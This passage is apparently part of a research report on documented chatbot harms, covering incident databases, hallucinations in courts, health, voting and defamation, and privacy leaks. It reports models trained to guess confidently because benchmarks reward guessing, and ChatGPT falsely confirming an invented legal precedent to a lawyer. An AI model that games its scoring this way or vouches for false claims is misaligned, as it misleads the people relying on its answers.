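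A harm must pass six stages to appear in any of these databases. Someone must be able to detect it, recognise AI as the cause, make a record and pass the record to someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition. If half of all cases got through each stage, only one in 64 would reach the end. The real odds vary enormously. A shocking reply from an American company's chatbot that spreads on social media has a good chance of being recorded, while a slow harm to people who speak another language has very little.

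Mengesha and colleagues tested the databases by trying to count American conversations about suicide or self-harm in which a chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. The AIID had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Only six of those twelve concerned individual people, and the rest were safety tests or general accounts of the problem. The OECD's monitor had 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles.

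They then used OpenAI's published figures and data on how many Americans use chatbots to estimate that there were about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. These numbers are probably too high, because OpenAI measured its failure rates on especially challenging conversations and the researchers applied them to all conversations on the subject. They also assumed that other companies' chatbots fail as often as ChatGPT. Even if the true figure for 2025 were a hundred times smaller, it would be 40,000, compared with a dozen entries in the AIID.

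The same estimate shows how a count can rise without chatbots becoming more dangerous. Conversations about suicide or self-harm tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million, but the number that went badly grew only 1.7-fold, so the share that went badly fell from about 60% to a third. Allowing for uncertainty in their inputs, Mengesha and colleagues gave 59% weight to the conclusion that each conversation was becoming safer as use grew, about 10% to each becoming more dangerous, and the remaining 32% to "unclassifiable".

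Published totals seldom come with such a calculation. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that the OECD's monitor recorded about 2,700 incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. It cautions that reporting habits and changes in collection methods affect these totals. The OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* found that incidents were rising in number but stable as a share of all the AI-related events its system detected. So incidents have roughly kept pace with news about AI, but a database of news stories can't show whether they have kept pace with use.

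### What 499 incidents involved

Li and colleagues' count of harms from generative AI is still the most careful. They combined the AIID and the AIAAIC repository and kept the 499 cases in which a generative system was at fault. They did not use the OECD's monitor, because it is automated and defines an incident more broadly. For each case they recorded the kind of output the system produced, up to two groups of people harmed, up to two kinds of harm, and every failure that contributed. Two of the researchers practised on a tenth of the cases, coded the rest independently, and settled every disagreement by discussion.

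Malicious use contributed to 198 of the 499 incidents, or 40%. In 86 incidents, the problem was how the developer had collected or used data, and in 80, someone had used AI secretly or where it was unwelcome. Hallucination contributed to 56, or 11%. Safety features failed or caused a new problem in only 13.

Malicious use was the most common failure among systems that produce images, video or audio, and many of those cases were deepfakes (faked recordings or pictures of real people). That does not make it the main problem with chatbots. Among systems that produce text, hallucination was a prevalent failure. Most of the recorded harm fell on third parties, usually through malicious or undisclosed use, while hallucination was the failure that most often harmed users themselves.

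Velázquez and colleagues found the opposite pattern in an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI. Most of the harm fell on the person using the system, and most of it was not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, which is plausible because older systems couldn't fake a chief executive's voice. But Li and colleagues classified incidents by hand, while Velázquez and colleagues used language models, so the method may explain some of the difference.

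Li and colleagues coded only six incidents as "unanticipated use", meaning that the developer had failed to foresee a plausible use of its system. This doesn't show that developers foresaw nearly everything, because the coders worked from public reports, which rarely reveal what a company had considered beforehand. Li and colleagues were cautious about cause. Their published abstract describes most incidents as "associated with" failures in how people used the systems, whereas an earlier draft said "caused by".

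### Slow harms and hidden uses

Incident databases record single events, so they miss slow harms. A person who gradually replaces their friends with a chatbot usually has no single event to report, unless something dramatic follows.

Other harms go uncounted because the people involved hide them. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay has good reason to hide it. The teacher may suspect it but be unable to prove it, and a school that punishes the student will normally do so in private. Even if the story got out, few reporters would write about one essay. Li and colleagues expect such concealed use, at school and at work, to be common but rarely recorded in the databases. Disputes over suspected use surface more easily. Seven incidents involved disagreement over whether someone had used AI, including false accusations of dishonesty.

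Problems that arise while developers are designing and testing a product can stay hidden too, because developers have little incentive to publicise them and, in most cases, no duty to. Deepfakes are probably overrepresented in the counts, because they are sensational and easy to explain.

Controlled trials can find harms that nobody involved would have noticed. The World Internet Conference describes a mathematics experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Those with an AI tutor that could give them the answers did better in practice sessions, but once they lost access to it, they scored about 17% lower on exams than students who had never had AI tools. During practice, students and teachers would have had good reason to think the tutor was helping, and there was no event for anyone to report, so the harm was visible only by comparing the two groups.

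Trials are much worse at detecting rare harms. If none of the 1,000 users in a trial comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as three in a thousand, by a standard statistical rule. Researchers also can't ethically assign suicidal people to a chatbot that might encourage suicide. And the company may have replaced the model by the time the results come out.

### Model cards compared with incidents

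Rao and colleagues made the most direct comparison between the risks that developers write about and the harms that later reach the news. For the developers' side, they used the Hugging Face model cards described in the first section. They downloaded 461,181 cards in July 2024, of which 64,116 (14%) had a section on risks. Only 9,668 of those contained any real information about risk. They used GPT-4o to extract 37,401 mentions of risks, including duplicates, from these cards.

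Rao and colleagues compared the model-card risks with two other collections. The MIT AI Risk Repository contains 967 risks from 43 published frameworks, and they treated it as the view of researchers. They took the harms from the AIID, which then held 869 incidents. GPT-4o sorted the model-card risks and the incidents into the repository's seven categories. It classified each item three times, and they kept a category only if it came up at least twice. The table leaves out the seventh category (social, economic and environmental harm), which accounted for 4% of incidents. The last column divides the incident share by the model-card share, so a figure above 1 means the category was more common among incidents than on the cards.

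| Category | Share of risks on model cards | Share of incidents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and abusive language | 44% | 27% | 0.6 |
| Capability failures | 37% | 24% | 0.6 |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% | 1.3 |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% | 5.5 |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% | 2.7 |
| Overreliance | 0.6% | 2% | 3.3 |

The two subjects that the cards mentioned most, bias and capability failures, accounted for just over half of the incidents, so those concerns were justified. The largest gap between the cards and the incidents was in malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up most of the malicious-use incidents and 15% of all incidents.

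Researchers came closer to matching the incidents on malicious use, which made up 17% of the risks in the MIT repository. Social, economic and environmental harm (18%), privacy and security (12%) and overreliance (7%) each made up a larger share of the repository than of the incidents, while misinformation (6%) made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues don't think the extra attention to social harms and overreliance is misplaced, because slow harms like these are less likely to make the news.

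Rao and colleagues conclude that developers have a blind spot for fraud and manipulation. That doesn't follow for the companies behind the big chatbots, because other people wrote most of the cards. OpenAI's early warnings about GPT-2 and GPT-3 focused on malicious use, so if it had a blind spot in those years, it was harm to the people using the model.

Risk sections copied from card to card also affect the percentages. Because the comparison counts duplicates, a warning about bias that 500 people copied from one popular model counts 500 times. The 44% therefore measures how often the warning appears, and is a much weaker measure of how many people thought of it.

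GPT-4o's sorting was accurate enough to support the large differences but not the small ones. When Rao and colleagues tested it on the MIT repository, which people had sorted by hand, it agreed with them 83% of the time. It put 32 of the 967 risks under malicious use and 26 under misinformation where the human coders had chosen another category, an error of about three percentage points in each case. Errors of that size can't explain the difference between 4% and 22% for malicious use, but they could account for the whole difference between 10% and 13% for misinformation. Some of the disagreements were debatable, since one risk can belong in two categories.

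The AIID covers AI of every kind, and the examples that Rao and colleagues give include a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray and an image search that returned a Barbie doll as the first female chief executive. We learn little about chatbots from either. The comparison also did not match incidents to the particular models whose cards omitted them. A speech-recognition model's card may be right to discuss accents and leave out investment fraud.

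The two columns could differ even if developers forecast harms perfectly. A danger that developers worry about and prevent will take up a large share of their warnings and a small share of incidents. The percentages also don't measure severity, so an embarrassing search result counts the same as a pensioner's financial ruin. And because each column adds up to 100%, a large increase in deepfake stories lowers the share for bias even if the number of bias cases stays the same.

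The data are also old for a fast-moving subject. The cards date from July 2024 and the incidents run to January 2025. In the cards, the share of risks concerning malicious use quadrupled between 2022 and 2024, though only to 4%. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports that the AIID held 1,366 incidents in March 2026. Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 a few months later, about two-thirds more than when Rao and colleagues used the database.

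### A newer count, of harm to children

In October 2026, Jiao and colleagues published a count of 1,331 incidents in which AI of any kind had harmed, or could plausibly have harmed, someone under 18. They took 1,143 of the incidents from the OECD's monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC repository and 47 from the AIID, and assigned each a single main failure.

Jiao and colleagues identified malicious use as the main failure in 228 incidents, or 17%, compared with the 40% that Li and colleagues found. Some of the difference must come from the subject, but much of it may come from how incidents were coded. Li and colleagues recorded every failure that contributed, whereas Jiao and colleagues chose one per incident. Jiao and colleagues' largest category, with 398 incidents, was "violation of contextual norms", meaning someone had used or offered a system in a setting where it broke expectations about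 safety or suitability for a child's age. Their coders had trouble with some boundaries, such as that between improper and malicious use. On a sample of 150 incidents, the coders' agreement about failures scored 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and researchers usually want more than 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions. Jiao and colleagues call these findings provisional.

Sexualised depictions were the most common specific harm to the child, with 316 incidents. In one case, pupils at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nudes. The girls had never used the app, so a safeguard that covers only its users could not have protected them. Another 79 incidents involved addiction or compulsive use, and 69 involved self-harm. Jiao and colleagues warn against reading these counts as a ranking of what harms children most, because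 dependence builds up in private and seldom produces an event that anyone reports.

Even so, overreliance or misleadingly human-like design was the main failure in 146 incidents, about three times as many as hallucination, with 47. By contrast, OpenAI published GPT-4 test scores for false answers but none for overreliance. The comparison is loose because the incidents include companion apps, voice assistants and other products besides general-purpose chatbots. In one incident, a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a character on the companion service Character.AI. Jiao and colleagues argue that testing single replies could not have caught the problem, because each message could have been within the rules.

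## What harm do false answers do?

False or inconsistent answers were the most common complaint in the Reddit posts described in the last section, but hallucination contributed to only 11% of the incidents that Li and colleagues counted. This is partly because most false answers do no damage.

Hallucinations are unintended, unlike disinformation, which people spread to deceive (a later section covers people who use chatbots for that). The user usually wanted a true answer, and the developer wanted to supply one.

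### Why models guess

For their paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The four researchers, three of whom work at OpenAI, argue that both stages of training encourage such guesses.

In pre-training, the problem is facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn to spell because spelling has regularities, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. The proof that such facts lead to errors compares writing statements with sorting them. Suppose a program has to separate true statements from an equal number of plausible false ones. Any language model can act as the sorter, by counting a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that never wrote falsehoods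 would therefore sort very well. But no program can sort birthdays it has never seen, because a wrong date looks just like a right one.

Kalai and colleagues show that a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate when sorting true statements from false ones. This holds if there are many wrong answers for each right one (a birthday has 364) and if the model's probabilities roughly match its training text. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthday questions wrong after pre-training, even if the text contains no mistakes.

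That doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished chatbot. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would never say anything false, and post-training could teach a model to decline when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues think this training hasn't worked better because of how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, so a model tuned to score well should always guess. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 75%. The researchers want developers to change the scoring of the main tests, because a few extra tests for hallucination can't outweigh the many that reward guessing.

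*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, and adds that the people who rate answers during post-training often prefer confident answers to hedged ones.

### From a false answer to a harm

A false answer harms the person who asked only if they believe it, act on it and fail to check it in time. Someone who gets the wrong release date for a film may believe it for years without being harmed.

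The wording of an answer gives users little help in deciding what to check. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports tests in which models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers, compared with 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2% of the time, so a user who distrusted only the hedged answers would still accept many errors. When a question left out something essential, as "Who won the final?" does, only 27 of 471 answers pointed out the gap or stated an assumption.

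Users check a chatbot's answers less when they trust it more, so OpenAI, like DeepMind's researchers, expected errors to grow more dangerous as models improved. People test a chatbot on subjects they know, find that it does well, and then trust it on subjects they don't know. Suppose one version of a chatbot is wrong in 10% of its answers and its users check 80% of them. If checking catches every error, 2% of answers are wrong and go unnoticed. If the next version is wrong in only 4% of its answers, but its users trust it more and check only 40%, the share of unnoticed wrong answers rises to 2.4%.

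The claim is coherent, but whether it is true depends on how quickly people stop checking. OpenAI published no measurement of that, though court records give some idea.

### Courts

In 2023 a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a claim against the airline Avianca, and it gave him precedents that did not exist. He tried to check one of the cases by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT said it was. The judge fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000.

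Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, began collecting court cases involving AI hallucinations in April 2025. He had 2,334 by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that his database generally covers only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It leaves out allegations, and it can't include hallucinations that nobody noticed. About 70% of the cases it held in June came from the United States, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), but Charlotin says that American court records are easier to get.

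Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total number of cases at 712 in December 2025, with about 90% of the decisions dating from that year. The numbers seem to have started falling in 2026. Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools.

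I would expect that fall to shrink somewhat as he finds more cases, and the totals bear this out.

The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. The December count was 712, so Charlotin must have found about 230 older cases since then. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way.

False citations in court filings can do considerable damage. Cronkite News (2025) reported that 12 of the 19 authorities in a lawyer's brief in an Arizona case over Social Security benefits were "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported". A federal judge in New York ended a case as a sanction for false citations and ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Another New York judge, Linda Kevins, has pointed out that opponents and courts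 also lose time and money, and that invented opinions can damage the reputations of the real judges named as their authors.

Charlotin doesn't think hallucinations are a major problem for the courts. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. He has a point, since courts receive millions of documents a year, but his database includes only the fabrications that someone caught. An opposing lawyer has a strong reason to check citations, while most people who get a false answer from a chatbot have no opponent with a reason to check it.

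The rise in cases in 2025 fits OpenAI's claim about accuracy and danger, since models were improving at the time. But lawyers were also using chatbots more, which would have produced more cases anyway. If the fall in 2026 holds up and Charlotin is right about its cause, better models have reduced this harm.

Specialist tools also give false answers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research products that look up documents before answering hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

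### Health

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide, which he bought online and ate for three months. He arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and became paranoid and began hallucinating. The bromide level in his blood was more than 200 times the normal upper limit. He spent three weeks in hospital and recovered.

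The doctors never saw his conversation, so nobody can say exactly what ChatGPT told him. When they asked an older version what could replace chloride, its suggestions included bromide. The answer included a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so a fact-checker might have found no error in the answer.

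*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how chatbots affect people's medical decisions. The 1,298 participants, all British adults, read descriptions of medical problems, tried to name a condition that could explain each one, and chose what to do, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, most often a search engine.

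When the researchers gave the models the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming the condition. Users often left out details the model needed, and when it offered several possibilities, they often picked the wrong one.

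The participants were not ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Still, the gap between 94.9% and 34.5% is so large that a model's score on medical questions is very weak evidence of how well its users will do.

### News and voting

EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is the largest test of chatbots on news. The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs in 14 languages. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle gave the headline result in DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which reported that 45% of answers misrepresented the news. That figure includes answers with poor sourcing, which aren't necessarily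 false. According to EBU (2025), 20% of answers had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing.

The broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences, so they are not neutral judges, although they also reported some improvement since an earlier BBC study. In a newer test, the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions on news topics. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The two tests used different questions and standards, so the difference between 20% and 36% doesn't mean that chatbots got worse.

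Questions about how to vote are a better guide to harm, because the harm a wrong answer could do is fairly clear. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good before the American midterm elections. The test covered ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google's search engine, using the exact wording of popular Google searches. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers on voting logistics contained at least one wrong or outdated fact. The share was about a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT.

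Many of these errors would not have stopped anyone from voting. Gardner estimates that 5.9% of answers could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or going to the polls on the wrong day.

de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, got a higher figure in June. They put questions about ten states to six models and found that 12% of the English answers to ordinary voter questions were outdated or inaccurate. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the date of the election as 4 November, a day late. Another 16% were incomplete or unclear, and some of these could also have cost someone a vote, since the category included answers that left out a required step. On the other hand, the researchers chose states with recent rule changes and legal disputes, where errors were most likely. They also reached five of the six models through developers' interfaces, which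 may lack the election safeguards in the public apps.

Spanish speakers got worse service in both tests. In de la Fuente and colleagues' test, 18% of Spanish answers were outdated or inaccurate. In Gardner's test, 32% of Spanish voting questions got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

Both tests examined chatbots' answers but did not measure whether those answers affected voting. A person told to vote on 4 November would very likely have heard the right date from someone else first, but someone with an unusual question about a postal ballot has fewer chances to be corrected.

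### Defamation

When a chatbot makes a false statement about a person, the damage depends on whether someone else believes it. Several people have threatened or brought lawsuits:

- Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT had described him as a convicted criminal in a bribery scandal. In fact he had helped to expose it. He dropped the matter the following year.
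- Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that he stood accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025.
- Robby Starbuck, an American activist, sued Meta in 2025 because its chatbot had linked him to the attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled within months, and he agreed to advise the company on its AI.

The Walters case shows how much the harm from a false answer depends on whether anyone believes it. The journalist soon found that the accusation was false and never published it, so Walters could not show that it had harmed him. The court also gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the statement as fact. Such warnings can protect a company in court even if many users ignore them.

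Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, claims more concrete damage in another suit. It alleges that it lost customers because Google's AI search summaries falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. A company may never learn about customers who read such a summary and didn't call.

### How often models guess now

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often models guess on a set of difficult factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in late October, reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

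The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of all its answers are false. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and has a rate of 59%. It answers about 12 of the other 20 wrongly and declines eight. A second model answers only 50 correctly but has a rate of 4%, so it gives two wrong answers and declines 48 times. Someone who can easily check answers might prefer the first model, but the second is probably safer for questions about medicines.

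The spread from 4% to 59% suggests that developers have considerable control over guessing, as Kalai and colleagues' argument implies. More cautious chatbots leave more questions unanswered, though, and developers have sometimes made their chatbots less cautious. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests whether chatbots repeat false claims in the news. The chatbots repeated them in 35% of answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, a rise that The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* also cites. Over the same year, the share of questions the chatbots declined fell from 31% to zero, so correct answers also rose, from 51% to 65%. Techzine describes a similar pattern in OpenAI's o3 model, which made more claims than its predecessors, and so made more correct claims as well as more false ones.

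### What developers foresaw

Developers identified the risk of false answers early and tested for it. DeepMind researchers explained in 2021 why models produce falsehoods, and OpenAI tested GPT-4 for false answers before releasing it. The GPT-4 system card came out in March 2023, two months before newspapers reported the Avianca court case.

It is less clear that anyone foresaw that lawyers would be among the victims. DeepMind's researchers named law and medicine as fields where bad information could do material harm, but they were mostly thinking of people seeking advice. OpenAI had legal experts among its testers and expected GPT-4 to affect legal services, but it made that prediction in a passage about jobs. Its warning that users who trusted the model would check it less describes Schwartz well, but its warning about unfamiliar subjects doesn't fit lawyers. They were working in their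 own field, and they had a professional duty to check and the databases to do so. Nothing in the GPT-4 system card would have led a judge to expect invented precedents.

OpenAI's main remedy was to warn people about the model's limits, and lawyers have had more such warnings than almost anyone. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford University, notes that false citations have continued despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses on AI. OpenAI's published tests of false answers scored only what the model wrote. A trial like Bean and colleagues', in which members of the public used the model to make a decision, would have come closer to measuring the harm.

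### Compared with what?

Gardner argues that AI systems that can't get simple facts right "should not be in the business of providing them". Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that people should consider the alternative, since few voters will spend hours researching their options at the county clerk's office. He would have recommended an ordinary internet search a year earlier, but he thinks chatbots have become increasingly accurate.

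Some evidence supports his view. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. Mike Caulfield, an expert on checking online information, told NPR that a teacher whose students did as well with a search engine would be "ecstatic". Counts of harm also leave out everyone who got a correct answer they would not otherwise have found.

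Bean and colleagues directly compared chatbots with people's usual methods in a trial and found that the chatbots had no advantage. They tested 2024 models, and all the participants could use a search engine. The trial doesn't settle what happens to someone who would otherwise have asked nobody or put off seeing a doctor.

The reply is weakest for lawyers. They would otherwise have used a legal database, which may miss a useful precedent but won't normally make one up. For everyone else, chatbots are becoming harder to compare with search, because search engines now put AI answers above their links. About 60% of Americans say they read such summaries, according to de la Fuente and colleagues, and two of the seven products in Gardner's test were part of Google Search.

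## How does chatbot use expose private information?

Many of the privacy exposures reported since chatbots were released have involved what users typed in. Before release, developers wrote mostly about privacy risks from a model's training text. They worried that a model might recite a stranger's phone number, infer someone's religion from the way they write, or help a stalker identify a person.

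OpenAI suggested in the privacy section of the GPT-4 system card, published on 14 March 2023, that handling longer inputs could limit privacy risks because the model would rely more on information the user supplied. On 20 March, a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations.

Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind had come closer in 2021. They expected people to confide in chatbots and warned that a chatbot could in theory steer the conversation to draw out more. In their example, a user asks what to cook for dinner and the chatbot asks how they are feeling. The researchers did not discuss software bugs or lawsuits. OpenAI had also used a short warning on ChatGPT's opening screen to ask users not to share sensitive information and to tell them that its trainers might review conversations.

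### What people tell chatbots

Many users ignored that request. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) studied conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats by people who let researchers publish them in return for free access to OpenAI's models. Details that could identify someone appeared in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code. The chats also contained sexual preferences and drug habits, which software that looks only for names and numbers would miss. People who agree to publication are unusual, so these percentages may not hold for ChatGPT as a whole.

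The translation figure suggests that much disclosure is a by-product of ordinary work. Someone who wants a letter translated pastes in the whole letter, including an address that may belong to somebody else. Users also have good reason to give details. Participants in the medical trial described in the last section did badly partly because they left out information the model needed, and anyone who learns from that mistake will tell the chatbot more.

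A chatbot's design also affects how much people disclose. Weidinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which people disclosed more to a human-like chatbot than to a machine-like one, and a study in which users of customer-service chatbots tolerated more intrusion from a chatbot they found useful. In the Reddit complaints described earlier, Li and colleagues found that users mostly treated privacy as something to trade for usefulness. That trade is hard to make well because a chat looks private even though the company stores a copy.

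### Software faults

OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the 2023 fault to a bug in redis-py, open-source software that ChatGPT used to fetch user information from a fast temporary store instead of checking the main database every time. Requests and replies travelled in order through shared connections. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the queue, and the next request could pick it up. This usually caused an error, but if the leftover reply was the right type of data, the server accepted it and showed it to the wrong person. A change OpenAI made that morning caused a surge in cancelled requests.

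Besides the chat titles, the bug may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. According to OpenAI's statement, as quoted by Slashdot, another subscriber could have seen an affected subscriber's name, email address, payment address, and the last four digits and expiry date of their card. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, fixed the bug, contacted the affected users and apologised.

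In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had left a database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million log entries, some of which contained chat histories. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported the problem. Questioning the language model before release would not have revealed the fault, because it was in the database's security and not in the model.

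### Company secrets

Samsung engineers leaked information by using ChatGPT as intended. Fortune (2023) reported that one employee pasted in confidential source code to get help with a faulty database, and another shared an entire meeting to have ChatGPT write the minutes. Samsung first limited staff to questions of 1,024 bytes, about a long paragraph, according to Dark Reading. It then banned such tools, though it later called the ban temporary.

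The Star's *Samsung bans staff's AI use after spotting ChatGPT data leak* (2023) reports that Samsung imposed the ban because data on an outside company's servers is difficult to retrieve and delete, and it feared other users might see that data. In an internal survey, 65% of respondents thought AI tools were a security risk.

It's unclear what the code contained, and there is no public evidence that a competitor obtained it. A competitor could have obtained it through the model only if OpenAI had trained on the conversation, the model had memorised the code, and someone had then extracted it. Samsung had still lost control of the code and had to rely on OpenAI to keep it safe.

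Employees at other companies also pasted confidential information into ChatGPT. Cyberhaven estimated in 2023 that 11% of what employees pasted into it was confidential, though the company sells software to prevent such leaks and so has an interest in the result. One executive pasted in his company's strategy document to have it turned into slides. A doctor entered a patient's name and diagnosis to get a letter to an insurer. The patient had no say in this and would not have seen a warning on ChatGPT's opening screen.

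### Shared conversations

Chatbots often have a button that creates a web link to a conversation, so that the user can send it to a friend. In the summer of 2025 it emerged that strangers could find many of these conversations:

- **ChatGPT:** Fast Company found about 4,500 shared conversations through Google in July. Users had ticked a box to make them "discoverable", but some probably did not realise what this meant. OpenAI removed the option within days and worked with search engines to remove the pages.
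- **Grok:** Forbes reported in August that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations. xAI's share button published them on pages that search engines could read, without warning users. They included medical questions and at least one password.
- **Meta AI:** Meta's app, launched in April, had a public feed for conversations that users chose to post. By June, journalists had found people posting medical and legal problems there, apparently without understanding that anyone could read them. Meta later added a clearer warning.

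A person who sends a link to one friend expects one reader, but any number of people can read a public web page. So although all three companies could say that the user had pressed a button, the user may not have meant to make the chat public. OpenAI had asked for consent and still decided that its feature gave people too many chances to share things by accident. Testing the feature on a few dozen ordinary users, then asking them who they thought could read their chats, would probably have exposed the misunderstanding.

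### Court orders

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023 for allegedly using its articles without permission, and other news organisations joined in. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how it used their work. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of a user deleting it. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the chat-preservation order stopped this for free and paid consumer accounts, but not for the enterprise and education versions. OpenAI's obligation to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), OpenAI still had to keep chats it had already saved, except those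 from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and also had to save the output of certain accounts that it and the news outlets had agreed on.

A second dispute concerned which chats OpenAI had to hand over. OpenAI says that the Times first demanded 1.4 billion. The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025) reports that an earlier request was for 120 million and that OpenAI itself offered 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search those 20 million and hand over only the relevant ones, arguing that 99.99% of them, all but about 2,000, had nothing to do with the case. Wang refused, because even chats that did not reproduce news articles could bear on OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair.

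District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. He held that users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI, so their privacy interests were weaker than those of people whose phone calls were secretly recorded. According to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI must produce millions of user conversation logs in discovery*, he also relied on three safeguards: the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and an existing order limiting who could see the logs. OpenAI has complied.

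In a letter quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI had instead compared ChatGPT conversations to email, arguing that courts don't let people who sue Google search through the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users. This comparison is harder to dismiss than the one with phone taps, since Gmail users also give their messages to a company voluntarily. Unlike Gmail, though, ChatGPT wrote half of each conversation, and the lawsuit was partly about its answers.

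How much this exposed users depends largely on how well OpenAI removed identifying details. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes the sample as randomly selected consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024, from which OpenAI would remove names, passwords and similar details. The Times' outside lawyers and their technical consultants could then read the chats. A Times spokesperson told Fox News that no user's privacy was at risk.

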